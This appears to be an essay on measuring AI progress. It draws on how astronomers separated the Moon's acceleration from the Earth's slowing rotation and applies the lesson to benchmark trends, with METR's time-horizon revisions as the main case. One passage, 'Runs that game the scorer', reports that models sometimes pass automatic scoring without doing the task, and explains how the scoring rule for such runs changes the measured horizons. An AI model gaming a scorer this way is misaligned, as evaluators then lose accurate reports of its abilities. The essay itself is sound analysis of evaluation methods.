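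Consistent results can also rest on a wrong assumption. The physicist Robert Dicke combined Spencer Jones's figure for the Moon, −11.22, with five ancient eclipses to calculate how much the Earth had slowed. The eclipses agreed closely, giving an average coefficient of 1.17 for the Sun with a standard error of 0.02. When Morrison repeated the calculation with −15 for the Moon, the average rose to 1.47, but the standard error was still 0.02.

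Users of historical time corrections still have to check which tidal acceleration was assumed for the Moon, because corrections for dates before 1955 depend on it. The data page *Earth rotation from ancient eclipse records* provides values for use only with a lunar ephemeris based on the same tidal acceleration.

### Modern checks

Lasers now give the best measurement of the Moon's slowing. Between 1969 and 1973 American astronauts and Soviet robotic landers left reflectors on the Moon, and observatories time pulses of laser light to them and back. They use atomic clocks, so a change in the Earth's rotation can't be mistaken for a change in the Moon's speed. *Tidal acceleration of the moon* reports an acceleration of −23.8 ± 4 from the first eight years of data. Stephenson and colleagues use a later value of −25.82, half of which is the −12.9 in the sum above.

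Spencer Jones's data had given −11.22 with a probable error of 0.44, so the result was off by nearly four probable errors. Morrison had already argued that the stated uncertainty should be at least twice as large. He and Ward later repeated the comparison with transits of Mercury from 1677 to 1973 and found an acceleration of −26 ± 2. This agreed with the laser measurements, so the method was sound even though its first precise result was too low.

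Ancient eclipse records show the long-term lengthening of the day more directly than modern instruments do, because irregular changes in the day's length over decades obscure the trend in modern measurements. The ancient records are less precise, but the clock error has had far longer to build up. For an eclipse in 700 BC, it is about five and a half hours.

Astronomers have to choose the eclipses carefully. For more than a century, they used old texts with no exact date. They assumed a value for the acceleration, used it to pick the most likely eclipse, and then calculated the acceleration from that eclipse. Newton called this "the identification game". His example is a poem by the Greek soldier Archilochus about the Sun going dark at midday. If the Earth's spin is assumed to be slowing by 19 parts per billion a century, the best match is an eclipse in 657 BC, which gives a slowing of 19.5.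 If the assumed figure is 22, the best match is an eclipse in 648 BC, which gives 22.2. Stephenson and colleagues leave out records whose date depends on the eclipse itself, and still have more than 180 Babylonian timings, as well as others from China, Greece and the Arab world.

Astronomers found that the day had lengthened by an average of 1.8 milliseconds a century, while tides alone should have lengthened it by 2.3. *Addendum 2020 to 'Measurement of the Earth's rotation'* (2021) used more eclipses and revised these figures to the equivalent of about 1.7 and 2.4. The tidal figure comes from the conservation of angular momentum, which requires the Earth's spin to lose as much as the Moon's orbit gains.

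Something is therefore speeding up the Earth's rotation, shortening the day by about 0.7 milliseconds a century. The main explanation is that land near the poles, which ice sheets pressed down during the last ice age, has been rising since they melted. This moves mass closer to the Earth's axis, so the Earth spins faster, as skaters do when they pull in their arms. Satellite measurements have shown the Earth becoming slightly less flattened, which supports this explanation.

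### What a leftover discrepancy can prove

Smith uses Spencer Jones's result as an example of a discrepancy that proved more valuable than agreement. Astronomers calculated an orbit as if they had included every force, compared it with observations, and looked for a pattern in the differences. They then looked for a physical cause, which Smith requires to have other effects that can be checked. The Earth's irregular rotation met this requirement because it also had to shift the apparent positions of Mercury, Venus and the Sun by amounts that astronomers could calculate in advance. Once astronomers had confirmed a cause, they included it in the next calculation and repeated the process with the smaller discrepancy that remained. The 0.7 milliseconds left after allowing for the tides is one such discrepancy.

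Smith also argues that a discrepancy with a confirmed cause supports the calculation that exposed it. The Moon's irregularity was never much more than 16 arcseconds, and Brown had to remove more than 1,400 gravitational effects, many of them large enough to distort the irregularity, before its shape was clear. If he had got them wrong, the remaining irregularity would probably not have matched Mercury's.

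Smith thinks the evidence for Brown's theory would have been weaker if the theory had fitted the Moon from the start. Astronomers adjust quantities such as masses and orbital shapes to match the observations, so a good fit may partly result from those adjustments.

Some discrepancies disappear when someone redoes the work. Irregularities in the motion of Uranus led astronomers to search for a tenth planet, until Myles Standish recalculated the orbit in 1993 with a better mass for Neptune and the irregularities disappeared. Newcomb had found a discrepancy in the orbit of Venus that was three times its probable error. It vanished when another astronomer redid the work in the 1950s, though he couldn't say exactly why. The most famous discrepancy, in the orbit of Mercury, was real. The orbit's long axis turns 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory allows. Astronomers spent more than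 fifty years looking for a physical cause, such as an undiscovered planet near the Sun, before Einstein explained it with a new theory of gravity.

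## Splitting a benchmark trend into model change and yardstick change

Astronomers could write the Moon's apparent acceleration as a sum, with a number of arcseconds for each cause. A benchmark trend also splits into a sum, but how much each cause contributes can depend on which cause is calculated first.

### Two ways to split the same rise

Let S(m, y) be the score of model m under yardstick y. Suppose a chart starts with an old model under an old yardstick and ends with a new model under a new one. It rises by S(new, new) − S(old, old), where the model always comes before the yardstick. One way to split this rise is to change the model first and the yardstick afterwards:

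S(new, new) − S(old, old) = [S(new, old) − S(old, old)] + [S(new, new) − S(new, old)]

This holds for any scores at all, because S(new, old) cancels. Only the model changes in the left-hand bracket, and only the yardstick in the right-hand one. Changing the yardstick first gives another split:

S(new, new) − S(old, old) = [S(old, new) − S(old, old)] + [S(new, new) − S(old, new)]

Suppose a tester raises the time limit on a set of tasks. The extra time hardly helps the old model, which usually gets stuck early, but the new model often runs out of time under the old limit.

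| | Old time limit | New time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30% | 32% |
| New model | 50% | 64% |

The score rises 34 points, from 30% to 64%. If we change the model first and then the time limit, the model accounts for 20 of those points and the limit for 14. In the reverse order, the model accounts for 32 and the limit for 2. Both splits are correct, because the new model beats the old one by 20 points under the old limit and by 32 under the new one. We therefore have to specify the time limit when we say how much the model really improved.

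The answers differ by 12 points because the longer limit raises the new model's score by 12 points more than the old model's. If it had raised both scores by 6 points, either order would have given 20 points of model change and 6 points of yardstick change.

Changes in test conditions can affect weak and strong models differently. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five scaffold components. The way the components interfered with one another reversed between an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter one.

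Bank forecasting has the same problem. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) points out that when inputs are replaced one at a time, their shares always add up to the total gap, but each share can change materially with the order of replacement. Its remedy is the Shapley value, which averages each input's contribution over all possible orders. For the invented table, that gives 26 points to the model and 8 to the time limit.

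*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) applies the same method to AI scores. A score can rise because a program can read more of the model's answers, or because the readable answers are better. For GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-3.1-8B, a substantial part of the gain came from better formatting.

The average is convenient, but the new model doesn't lead by 26 points on either yardstick in the example. Publishing all four scores is more useful because readers can then calculate whichever comparison they need.

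### Which scores a tester needs

If a yardstick change shifts every score by the same amount, testing one model under both yardsticks is enough to measure the shift. Any model will do, as long as its weights are frozen and the tester runs it enough times to average out the noise.

One model can't show that the shift is uniform, though. For that the tester needs several, from weak to strong. They serve as anchors, fixed points that place the old and new results on one scale. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, fits a straight line to such data:

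new score = α + β × old score

If β is 1, every model's score shifts by α. If β is more than 1, stronger models gain more from the change or lose less. In the invented table β is 1.6, so the part of the gain due to model change is 20 points under the old limit and 32 under the new one. A straight line always fits two models perfectly, so it takes at least three to check whether the relationship is linear.

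A shift can also be uniform on one scale but not on another. Costa compared six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. β was about 1.31 in percentages and 0.98 in log odds, a scale that stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. A tester therefore has to choose the scale before asking whether the two splits agree.

Six models are also too few to settle whether β differs from 1. Costa calculates that with six or seven models, a tester has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 25%. Detecting a 10% difference would take about 23 to 31 models with similar noise and a similar spread of scores, or fewer if the models were spread more widely across the old range. Few benchmark revisions have that many models scored on both versions. In Costa's data, for example, seven models link the original and revised versions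 of METR's time-horizon test.

Testers also have to vary the model and the yardstick separately. If each model runs only in its own scaffold, nobody can tell how much each contributed to the score. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) examined this problem in coding agents. Across all published runs on SWE-bench Verified, scaffolds seemed to account for 38% of the variation in ability, but for most of those runs, neither the model nor the scaffold appeared in any other run. Where models and scaffolds overlapped enough to separate their effects, models accounted for 81–91% of the variation on the two leaderboards studied, scaffolds for 5–14%, and particular pairings for 4–5%. These shares describe differences between agents, not a trend over time, but failing to separate model and scaffold effects could mislead a trend analysis in the same way. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*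 (2026) avoids the problem by varying the model and the scaffold independently on a fixed set of tasks.

Sometimes one of the four scores can't be measured, for example because a company has withdrawn the old model or the AI judge that scored the old test. Either mixed score, S(new, old) or S(old, new), is enough to split the whole trend into model change and yardstick change, but checking whether the two possible splits agree requires both. If the new model solves everything on the old test, its true gain there may be larger than the measured gain.

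Many benchmarks are also hard to run again. *InclusionMed* (2026), an index of medical benchmarks, found enough material for direct reproduction in only 104 of 388 candidates. It recommends comparing models on the remaining benchmarks, under the same conditions, when the index's set of benchmarks changes.

### What a published curve leaves open

A typical chart shows each model's score only under the yardstick of its own time, so it contains S(old, old) and S(new, new) but not S(old, new) or S(new, old).

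Suppose the best published score is 40% one year, 50% the next and 60% the year after. Models may have gained 10 points a year on a constant yardstick, gained 15 points a year while the test became 5 points harder each year, or not improved while the test became 10 points easier each year. Adding any amount to the model's part at each date and subtracting the same amount from the yardstick's part leaves the curve unchanged.

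A gradual change in the models and a gradual change in the yardstick can also produce the same bend in the curve, as changes in the Moon's speed and in the length of the day did. More data points or a smoother line don't help distinguish the two.

The chart does allow fair comparisons between models tested at the same time with the same yardstick. It can show that one company's model beat another's in March, even if it can't show how much either company's models had improved since the year before.

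### Testing the lessons of the Moon

Laplace found a real cause of the Moon's apparent acceleration and calculated that it explained the whole effect, but it explained only a little over half. Benchmark trends can be misread in the same way. Suppose scores rise by 10 points, while a new scaffold adds 10 points to a frozen model and a stricter answer key takes away 8. The models have gained 8 points, but a tester who measured only the scaffold's effect might conclude that they had not improved.

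In this example, as in the Moon's case, the parts have opposite signs. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) found that a fixed model's score changes substantially with the period its test data come from, in opposite directions on two datasets. Scores on a benchmark that keeps adding recent items could therefore drift up or down even for a fixed model. The total drift is enough to correct an old chart, but extending the chart into the future requires knowing each part, because the parts may not keep offsetting each other.

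When astronomers read ephemeris time from the Moon, they could no longer see errors in their tables of its motion. An AI index can similarly hide a trend if its standard depends on the models it measures. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) recalculates each benchmark's weight every period from the models available by then. When the leading models all score about the same on a benchmark, its weight falls towards zero.

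This is sensible for choosing between current models but awkward for measuring progress. A model that scores 90% on one test and 30% on another averages 60% if the tests have equal weights. If the easier test's weight is cut to zero, the same model's average drops to 30%. Unlike the astronomers, anyone with the original scores can undo the change by recalculating the whole series with fixed weights.

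The best evidence that the Earth was an unreliable clock was that the Sun and Mercury showed the same error as the Moon. A change in the yardstick should likewise appear in other models' scores. AI testers have an advantage over astronomers because they can use frozen models, which do not improve. Astronomers had no body that they knew to be moving at a constant speed, so they had to compare several moving ones.

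A clock error shifts the apparent position of every body in proportion to its speed, but a change in a benchmark can affect some models and not others. If a scorer starts to accept another date format, for example, it raises the scores of only the models that use that format. A steady score from one frozen model is therefore weak evidence that the yardstick is steady for all models.

The Moon raises the tides that slow the Earth's rotation, so the object astronomers were measuring was changing their clock. Better models change benchmarks in a similar way. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes a "benchmark treadmill" in which progress uses up the easy items first, and people have to keep writing new ones. *Harder Than the Task* (2026) gives a recent example, the shift from grading answers to simple prompts towards testing agents that fix code or search websites. Testers tend to replace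 a test because models have improved, so yardstick changes cluster where progress has been fastest.

Unlike the slowing Earth, which made the Moon seem to speed up, a harder test makes models seem to improve less than they have.

### Where the analogy fails

Astronomers had a theory of gravity that predicted where the Moon should be, so a discrepancy suggested that the calculation had left out a force or that the clock was wrong. No comparable law predicts how much better next year's model should be. A trend line fitted to past scores only summarizes them, so a model that scores above it may be unusually good or may have had an easier test.

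Little data is available for a law based on computing power. Of the 62 AI systems in Costa's audit, only seven had both a public estimate of the computing power used to train them and a METR time horizon.

The day lengthens very slowly, while a benchmark can change overnight when its owner corrects the answer key. A sudden change is easier to account for if the owner announces it and tests some models on both the old and new versions. If one release includes several changes, though, those tests show only their combined effect. Benchmarks can also drift gradually, for example when the people who vote on answers become harder to please.

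The most serious difference from the Moon's case is that AI companies target benchmarks. They see which ones get attention and can train for them, whereas timing the Moon doesn't change how it moves. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) warns that public benchmarks are increasingly prone to inflated scores as models advance. *The Evaluation Trap* (2026) goes further, arguing that the design of benchmarks determines what researchers can recognise as progress and which lines of research they can pursue.

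The identity can't detect gains from leaked answers. If a developer trains a new model on leaked answers, the model scores higher than its predecessor even under the old yardstick, so the extra points go into the model's part. Retesting frozen models doesn't reveal the leak either, because their training ended before it and their scores stay the same. To detect it, someone has to test the new model on fresh items that require the same skill.

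### Checking a yardstick without a better one

Re-testing a frozen model shows that a benchmark has changed, but not which version of the benchmark is better. Maguire, Moser and Maguire (2016) similarly ask, in *Understanding the foundations of measurement*, how the judges of a clock contest could recognise a new clock as the winner if it outperformed every existing standard.

The philosopher Hasok Chang studied the problem through the history of thermometers. *Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU lecture notes on his 2004 book of that name, compares three thermometers that agree at 0 and 100 degrees. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26. To find out which liquid expands evenly with temperature, an experimenter would already have to know the temperature. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement, where a measurement relies on a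 law that nobody can test without already having the measurement.

Benchmarks have the same problem. No one can observe a model's ability directly, so no one can look up how scores depend on it.

In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to get around the difficulty by mixing hot and cold water in known amounts and calculating what the temperature of the mixture should be. Where his calculation gave 40 degrees, on a scale with boiling water at 80, mercury read 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2, so he chose mercury. But he had assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature, and John Dalton objected that nobody had established this.

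In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault used a test that needed much less theory. Thermometers of one type must at least agree with each other. Mercury thermometers failed this test, since two made with different glass read 360.5 and 354 degrees when an air thermometer read 350. Air thermometers filled with air at different densities agreed to within 0.3 degrees, so Regnault used air for high temperatures.

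Benchmark makers could apply Regnault's test by having two teams write separate versions of a benchmark to the same specification. If the versions give the same models clearly different scores, at least one is unreliable. Agreement would be encouraging but not conclusive. As the NYU notes point out, several types of thermometer might each have passed the test and still disagreed with one another.

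Regnault even used a mercury thermometer to correct for a little air in the thin tubes of his apparatus, where the thermometer's faults hardly mattered. Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration. People start with a standard they know is imperfect and use it to build a better one, which may then expose the faults of the first. His example is scratched glasses that still let him see their scratches. Spencer Jones did much the same when he used observations timed by the Earth's rotation to show that the rotation was irregular.

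Eran Tal, a philosopher of measurement, drew a more troubling conclusion from atomic clocks. The world's standard time, UTC, is a weighted average of many clocks, and those that have agreed well with earlier results get more weight. According to *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism* (Isaac 2019), Tal takes the success of this procedure to be primarily knowledge about how instruments behave. He calls it a "conceptual mistake" to divide the stability of a standard into a human part and a natural part.

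A benchmark trend can still be split this way, because the identity only compares scores under two named yardsticks. It doesn't determine how much of either yardstick's stability comes from nature. Tal's argument applies more strongly to anyone who treats real gain under one yardstick as a fact about ability in general.

Isaac thinks measurement can still reveal facts that don't depend on human choices if methods with different assumptions converge. His main example is Avogadro's constant, which relates the number of particles in a substance to its amount. Jean Perrin worked it out from the random jiggling of particles in a fluid. Robert Millikan got a similar value from the electric charge on oil drops, an experiment in which the jiggling was noise. It would be hard to make the two results agree by redefining terms.

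For AI, this suggests looking for agreement between tests that different people have built on different principles. But in Costa's audit, 52 of 71 quantitative results came from METR's time-horizon programme, and results that share tasks and methods can share errors. Tests can also agree because developers trained for several of them at once.

Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, doubts that gradual refinement, which worked for physical quantities, will settle what well-being questionnaires measure. Benchmarks of broad abilities may be more like those questionnaires than like thermometers, since people can disagree about what a word such as "reasoning" should cover.

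Even so, timekeeping offers a practical rule for changing a yardstick. As Essen (1968) describes, physicists and astronomers set atomic time to agree with astronomical time on 1 January 1958. They kept both running, so the growing gap between them recorded changes in the Earth's rotation. A benchmark's owner could likewise run the old and new versions on the same models before retiring the old one.

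## The same models measured on a revised test: METR's time horizons

In January 2026 METR revised the test behind its time-horizon chart, ran some of the same AI models on the old and new versions, and published both sets of results. The test reports results in minutes of human work, a unit that ought to remain comparable when the tasks change. Comparing the same models' results on the two versions shows how far it did.

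### From human working time to a curve

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. It measures how hard a task the model can manage rather than how long the model works, since AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. Of these, 66 are single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 97 take between a minute and about 30 hours. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. The other seven are machine learning research problems, rated at eight hours each.

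METR paid professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks, and its own staff did the shortest ones. It recorded more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no usable human time.

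Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and METR counted every run as a pass or a fail. For each model separately, a program fitted the curve

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the time horizon. β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The program finds the h and β that make the observed passes and fails most likely.

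The formula means that the odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal (h/t)^β. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, which imply a β of about 1. Its odds were therefore roughly h/t. They were even on a 59-minute task, four to one (80%) on a 15-minute task, and one to four (20%) on a task of about four hours.

Some tasks are close variants of each other, so METR groups them into families and weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of nine tasks then counts three times as much as a task in a family of its own. With equal weights, it would count nine times as much.

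Finally, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. The horizon had doubled every 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not affect this figure. For example, METR estimates that using the ordinary average of human times would increase task lengths by about 25%. If every task length rose by the same proportion, the doubling time would not change.

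The smooth curve hides a lot of variation between tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The estimate therefore depends on which tasks are in the test. Kwa and colleagues expected an unusually easy or hard selection to raise or lower all models' horizons together, so they trusted the slope of the trend more than any single horizon.

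### The January 2026 revision

That expectation did not hold when METR changed the selection of tasks. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. The revised test has 228 tasks, about 102 of them unchanged. Most of the tasks METR removed or updated had confusing instructions or scoring errors, or were easy to game. For 13 of the updated tasks, METR changed only the human completion time it assigned, so the same problem moved to a different point on the scale.

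The number of tasks that take humans eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which made time-horizon estimates for strong models more precise. The upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. However, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

METR also changed the software that runs the test, and it re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. The doubling times came out as follows.

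| Models released | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, with version 1.0 estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The agreement between the two trend lines since 2019 is only partly reassuring, because both lines start with the same three values. Those values come from models so much older and weaker than the others that they strongly influence the slope. The revision lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised those for recent models, which made the series more curved but not steeper overall.

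METR describes progress as 20% more rapid under the new version for models released since 2023. The doubling time is about 20% shorter, but that means 26% more doublings a year, up from 2.2 to 2.8. The time horizon grows 4.6-fold a year on the old version and 6.9-fold on the new one.

The two figures come from somewhat different sets of models. Lines fitted through only the seven models with both estimates in METR's table give a doubling time of about 174 days on the old version and 138 on the new one. The ratio is the same as before, so the difference in doubling time comes from the test rather than the selection of models.

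In response to the revision, the post *METR Time Horizons* said the most relevant news was that METR's estimates of AI progress "have gotten a lot faster". It put current growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. But the old version of the test already gave a doubling time of 109 days since 2024, which also implies about tenfold growth a year. Most of the contrast is between the earlier and recent periods, and it appears in both versions. The rest came from the change of test, which is not evidence that models had started to improve faster.

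### How much of the rise came from the test

The estimates for the seven models show where the extra growth came from. A change of +1 in the last column would mean the revision doubled the estimated horizon.

| Model | Version 1.0 (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −0.63 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −1.24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +0.10 |
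| o3 | 94 | 121 | +0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +0.23 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +0.15 |

From the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the time horizon grew 34-fold (5.09 doublings) on the old test and 89-fold (6.47 doublings) on the new one. The two releases were about 750 days apart, so the doubling time was 147 days on the old test and 116 on the new one.

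If a chart kept the old estimate for GPT-4 and used the new one for Opus 4.5, it would rise from 8.5 to 320 minutes, or about 5.2 doublings. As with the invented time limit in the previous section, how much of this rise comes from the revision depends on which model links the two versions. If Opus 4.5 links them, the models account for 5.09 doublings and the revision adds 0.15. If GPT-4 links them, the models account for 6.47 doublings and the revision subtracts 1.24.

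The spliced chart would also hide most of the change. Its doubling time would be 143 days, close to the old version's 147, even though its latest point came from the new test.

A line fitted through the logarithms of the seven pairs has a slope of about 1.26, so each doubling on the old version corresponds to about 1.26 doublings on the new one. By Costa's calculation, seven models are enough to reliably detect only differences of about 25% or more, so this 26% difference is near the limit. The slope also depends heavily on the two versions of GPT-4. For the November version, the confidence interval for the time horizon was 4.0 to 16.1 minutes on the old test and 1.6 to 7.5 minutes on the new one.

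METR notes that the new doubling time lies within the old confidence interval, but explains that this is weak reassurance. The interval shows how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks. The two versions share many tasks, so their results should agree more closely than that.

METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. It considers the new suite better overall, and there are good reasons to prefer it, since it has fewer faulty tasks and more long ones. But 5.09 and 6.47 are both real gains by the definition used here, because each was measured on a single version of the test. Models improved enormously on both versions, but the revision changes how fast they seem to have improved.

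The original study had already found a different slope on tasks from another source. For models released in 2024, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 104 days on METR's tasks and about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified. They suspected that SWE-bench Verified's human-time estimates were too short for the easiest tasks, which would make weak models' horizons too short and the trend too steep.

### New software on old tasks

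METR had changed the tasks and the software together, so it ran extra tests to separate their effects. The old software, Vivaria, was METR's own. The new software, Inspect, comes from the UK AI Security Institute and is widely used. METR ran three models in all four combinations of tasks and software. The table gives the models' time horizons in minutes. These figures differ slightly from the main estimates.

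| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

For o3, switching from Vivaria to Inspect lowers the time horizon by 17% on the old tasks but raises it by 3% on the new ones. Switching to the new tasks raises o3's horizon by 23% under Vivaria and by 53% under Inspect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon hardly changes.

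METR ran two more models on the old tasks only. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes under Inspect, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 289 to 270. When METR compared scores task by task, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria. METR took this as evidence that both models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including the prompts. Only three individual tasks showed a significant difference.

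METR concluded that the software explained a relatively small part of the revision's effect. The results on the new tasks support this, although GPT-4o's 35% fall on the old tasks is not small. The estimate for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 also fell by 35%, and the software cannot explain that fall because METR ran the model on the new tasks while still using Vivaria.

### An error in the fitting

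On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The program had been applying a penalty proportional to β² when it calculated the most likely values of h and β, which made every curve a little too shallow.

The effect depended on the model's strength. Most tasks in the suite are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so its results mainly determine the part of the curve where success is common. A curve that is too shallow through those points reaches 50% at a longer task length, which makes the estimated horizon too long. For a weak model, most tasks are longer than its horizon, and the same error tends to make the estimate too short.

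According to METR, the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling, and had less effect on earlier models. METR had used the same formula throughout, but the error grew as models approached the upper end of the task suite, which made the trend too steep.

This correction was much easier to apply than the change of tasks. METR had already recorded whether each run passed or failed, so it could recalculate the horizons of all its models, including those it could no longer test.

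Other choices in the analysis matter too, including the shape of the curve and the treatment of uncertain human times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses a more flexible curve. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tried several treatments of uncertain human times, and each changed doubling times by less than 10%.

### Runs that game the scorer

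A model can sometimes pass the automatic scoring without doing the task as intended. METR uses AI models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for such runs. Several people review the suspicious runs and decide whether to change their scores before METR fits the curve. In its description of this procedure, METR does not specify what score a confirmed case receives.

The choice could change the measured horizon substantially. Suppose a model legitimately completes half of the two-hour tasks and games the scorer on another tenth. If METR counts the gamed runs as failures, the success rate is 50% and the horizon is two hours. If it counts them as passes, the rate is 60%, which implies a horizon of three hours with a β of 1. If newer models game the scorer more often, the rule affects the slope of the trend as well as each model's result. Better detection would also affect both, unless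 METR applied it to the stored runs of older models too.

METR now also chooses a scaffold for each model after trying it on a small set of practice tasks. The options include commercial products such as Claude Code and Codex. In the original study, most models used the same basic scaffold. Adapting the scaffold may better measure what each model can do, but the trend then includes improvements in scaffolds. METR has also cut the number of runs per task from eight to six, which adds only a little noise.

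### The November 2026 update

By early 2026 the strongest models were becoming too capable for version 1.1 to measure well, since it has no tasks longer than 30 hours. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) cites an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A few tasks could change such an estimate considerably. Leaving out the public tasks, for example, lowered this one to about 7 hours. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

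On November 20, 2026, METR published an update with more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models for abilities that could speed up AI research and development. METR found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse on work that required judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

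Doubling times from different suites can show a change of pace only if they cover the same period and the same kind of tasks. Suppose a new suite gave 110 days. Progress would seem to have sped up compared with version 1.1's 131 days for models since 2023, but slowed down compared with the same version's 89 days for models since 2024. Newsroom America gives the doubling time in the original chart as four months, but Kwa and colleagues had found seven. Anyone who compared the four-month figure with version 1.1's 131 days would see no acceleration.

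When METR revised its test suite in January, the same models' time horizons changed by anywhere from −57% to +55%. It is therefore risky to put old and new results on one chart by assuming that a minute of human work means the same thing in every suite. Connecting the results reliably still requires anchor models that have been run on both suites.

Such models are hard to find when the new tasks are much longer. The old suite cannot measure the strongest models reliably, because their horizons exceed 16 hours. Weak models would fail nearly all the longest new tasks, so their results would be of little use for comparing those tasks with the old ones. The most useful models for linking the suites are between these two extremes.

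An error from switching test suites distorts the trend most when the series is short. If horizons double every four months, a one-year chart should show three doublings. Suppose the chart switches suites partway through, and the switch alone shifts results by half a doubling, less than the shift for GPT-5 in January. The apparent doubling time would then be 3.4 months if the new suite gave longer horizons, or 4.8 months if it gave shorter ones. Over seven years, the same shift would hardly change the estimate.

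### Models that METR cannot run again

The January comparison depended on GPT-4 still being available. If METR had been unable to run either version of it, the table would have shown only the other five models, with increases of 7% to 55%, and the new test would have seemed slightly easier for every model. Only the results for the two oldest models showed that the test also widened the gap between older and newer models, and companies usually withdraw older models first.

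METR gives three reasons for leaving out 19 of its 33 models. Some were no longer publicly available. Others, such as GPT-2, whose weights are public, would have needed major changes to the scaffold. The rest had been far behind the best models when they came out and were unlikely to affect the trend.

The original study already had this problem. OpenAI had withdrawn the first versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so Kwa and colleagues tested later models that the company advertised as equivalent and plotted them at the release dates of the first versions. GPT-2 could not handle enough text for METR's scaffold, so the researchers assigned it a score of zero on all the longer tasks. They reasoned that it would have failed them because the much stronger substitute for GPT-3 had scored zero.

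These substitutions probably have little effect on the long-run trend. A lead author of the study argues in a later note for METR that the slope is much the same whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. Kwa and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the single-step tasks, using only models released since 2023, and got a doubling time of 191 days, close to the 212 days for the whole series. But a long-run average can't show whether progress has recently sped up. The answer depends more on models from 2023 and 2024, and the January revision changed their estimates substantially.

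After a company withdraws a model, METR can still use the stored results to refit the curve, drop a faulty task or change the score of a gamed run. But it cannot find out how the model would have done on a new task, so the best time to collect that information is just before the withdrawal. METR tested the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and o1-preview on the new tasks before the models became unavailable. It was still using Vivaria at the time, so neither model has a result for the new tasks under Inspect.

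## Unchanged models scored by different judges and under different conditions

METR's horizons moved mainly because the tasks changed. Scores can also change when the tasks and models stay the same, because they depend on who judges the answers and how the tester runs the model.

### Voters who became harder to please

The best evidence of drift in human judges comes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for one, call a tie or click "both are bad". Chen and colleagues analysed 1,260,967 of these votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of frozen models.

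Chen and colleagues compared each pair of models only with itself over time. Within a pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1% over the whole period. Few pairs stayed on the site throughout, so this trend combines many pairs whose periods on the site overlapped. As a simpler check, they took the 14 pairs that people judged often in both 2023 and 2024. The share rose in all 14 pairs, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

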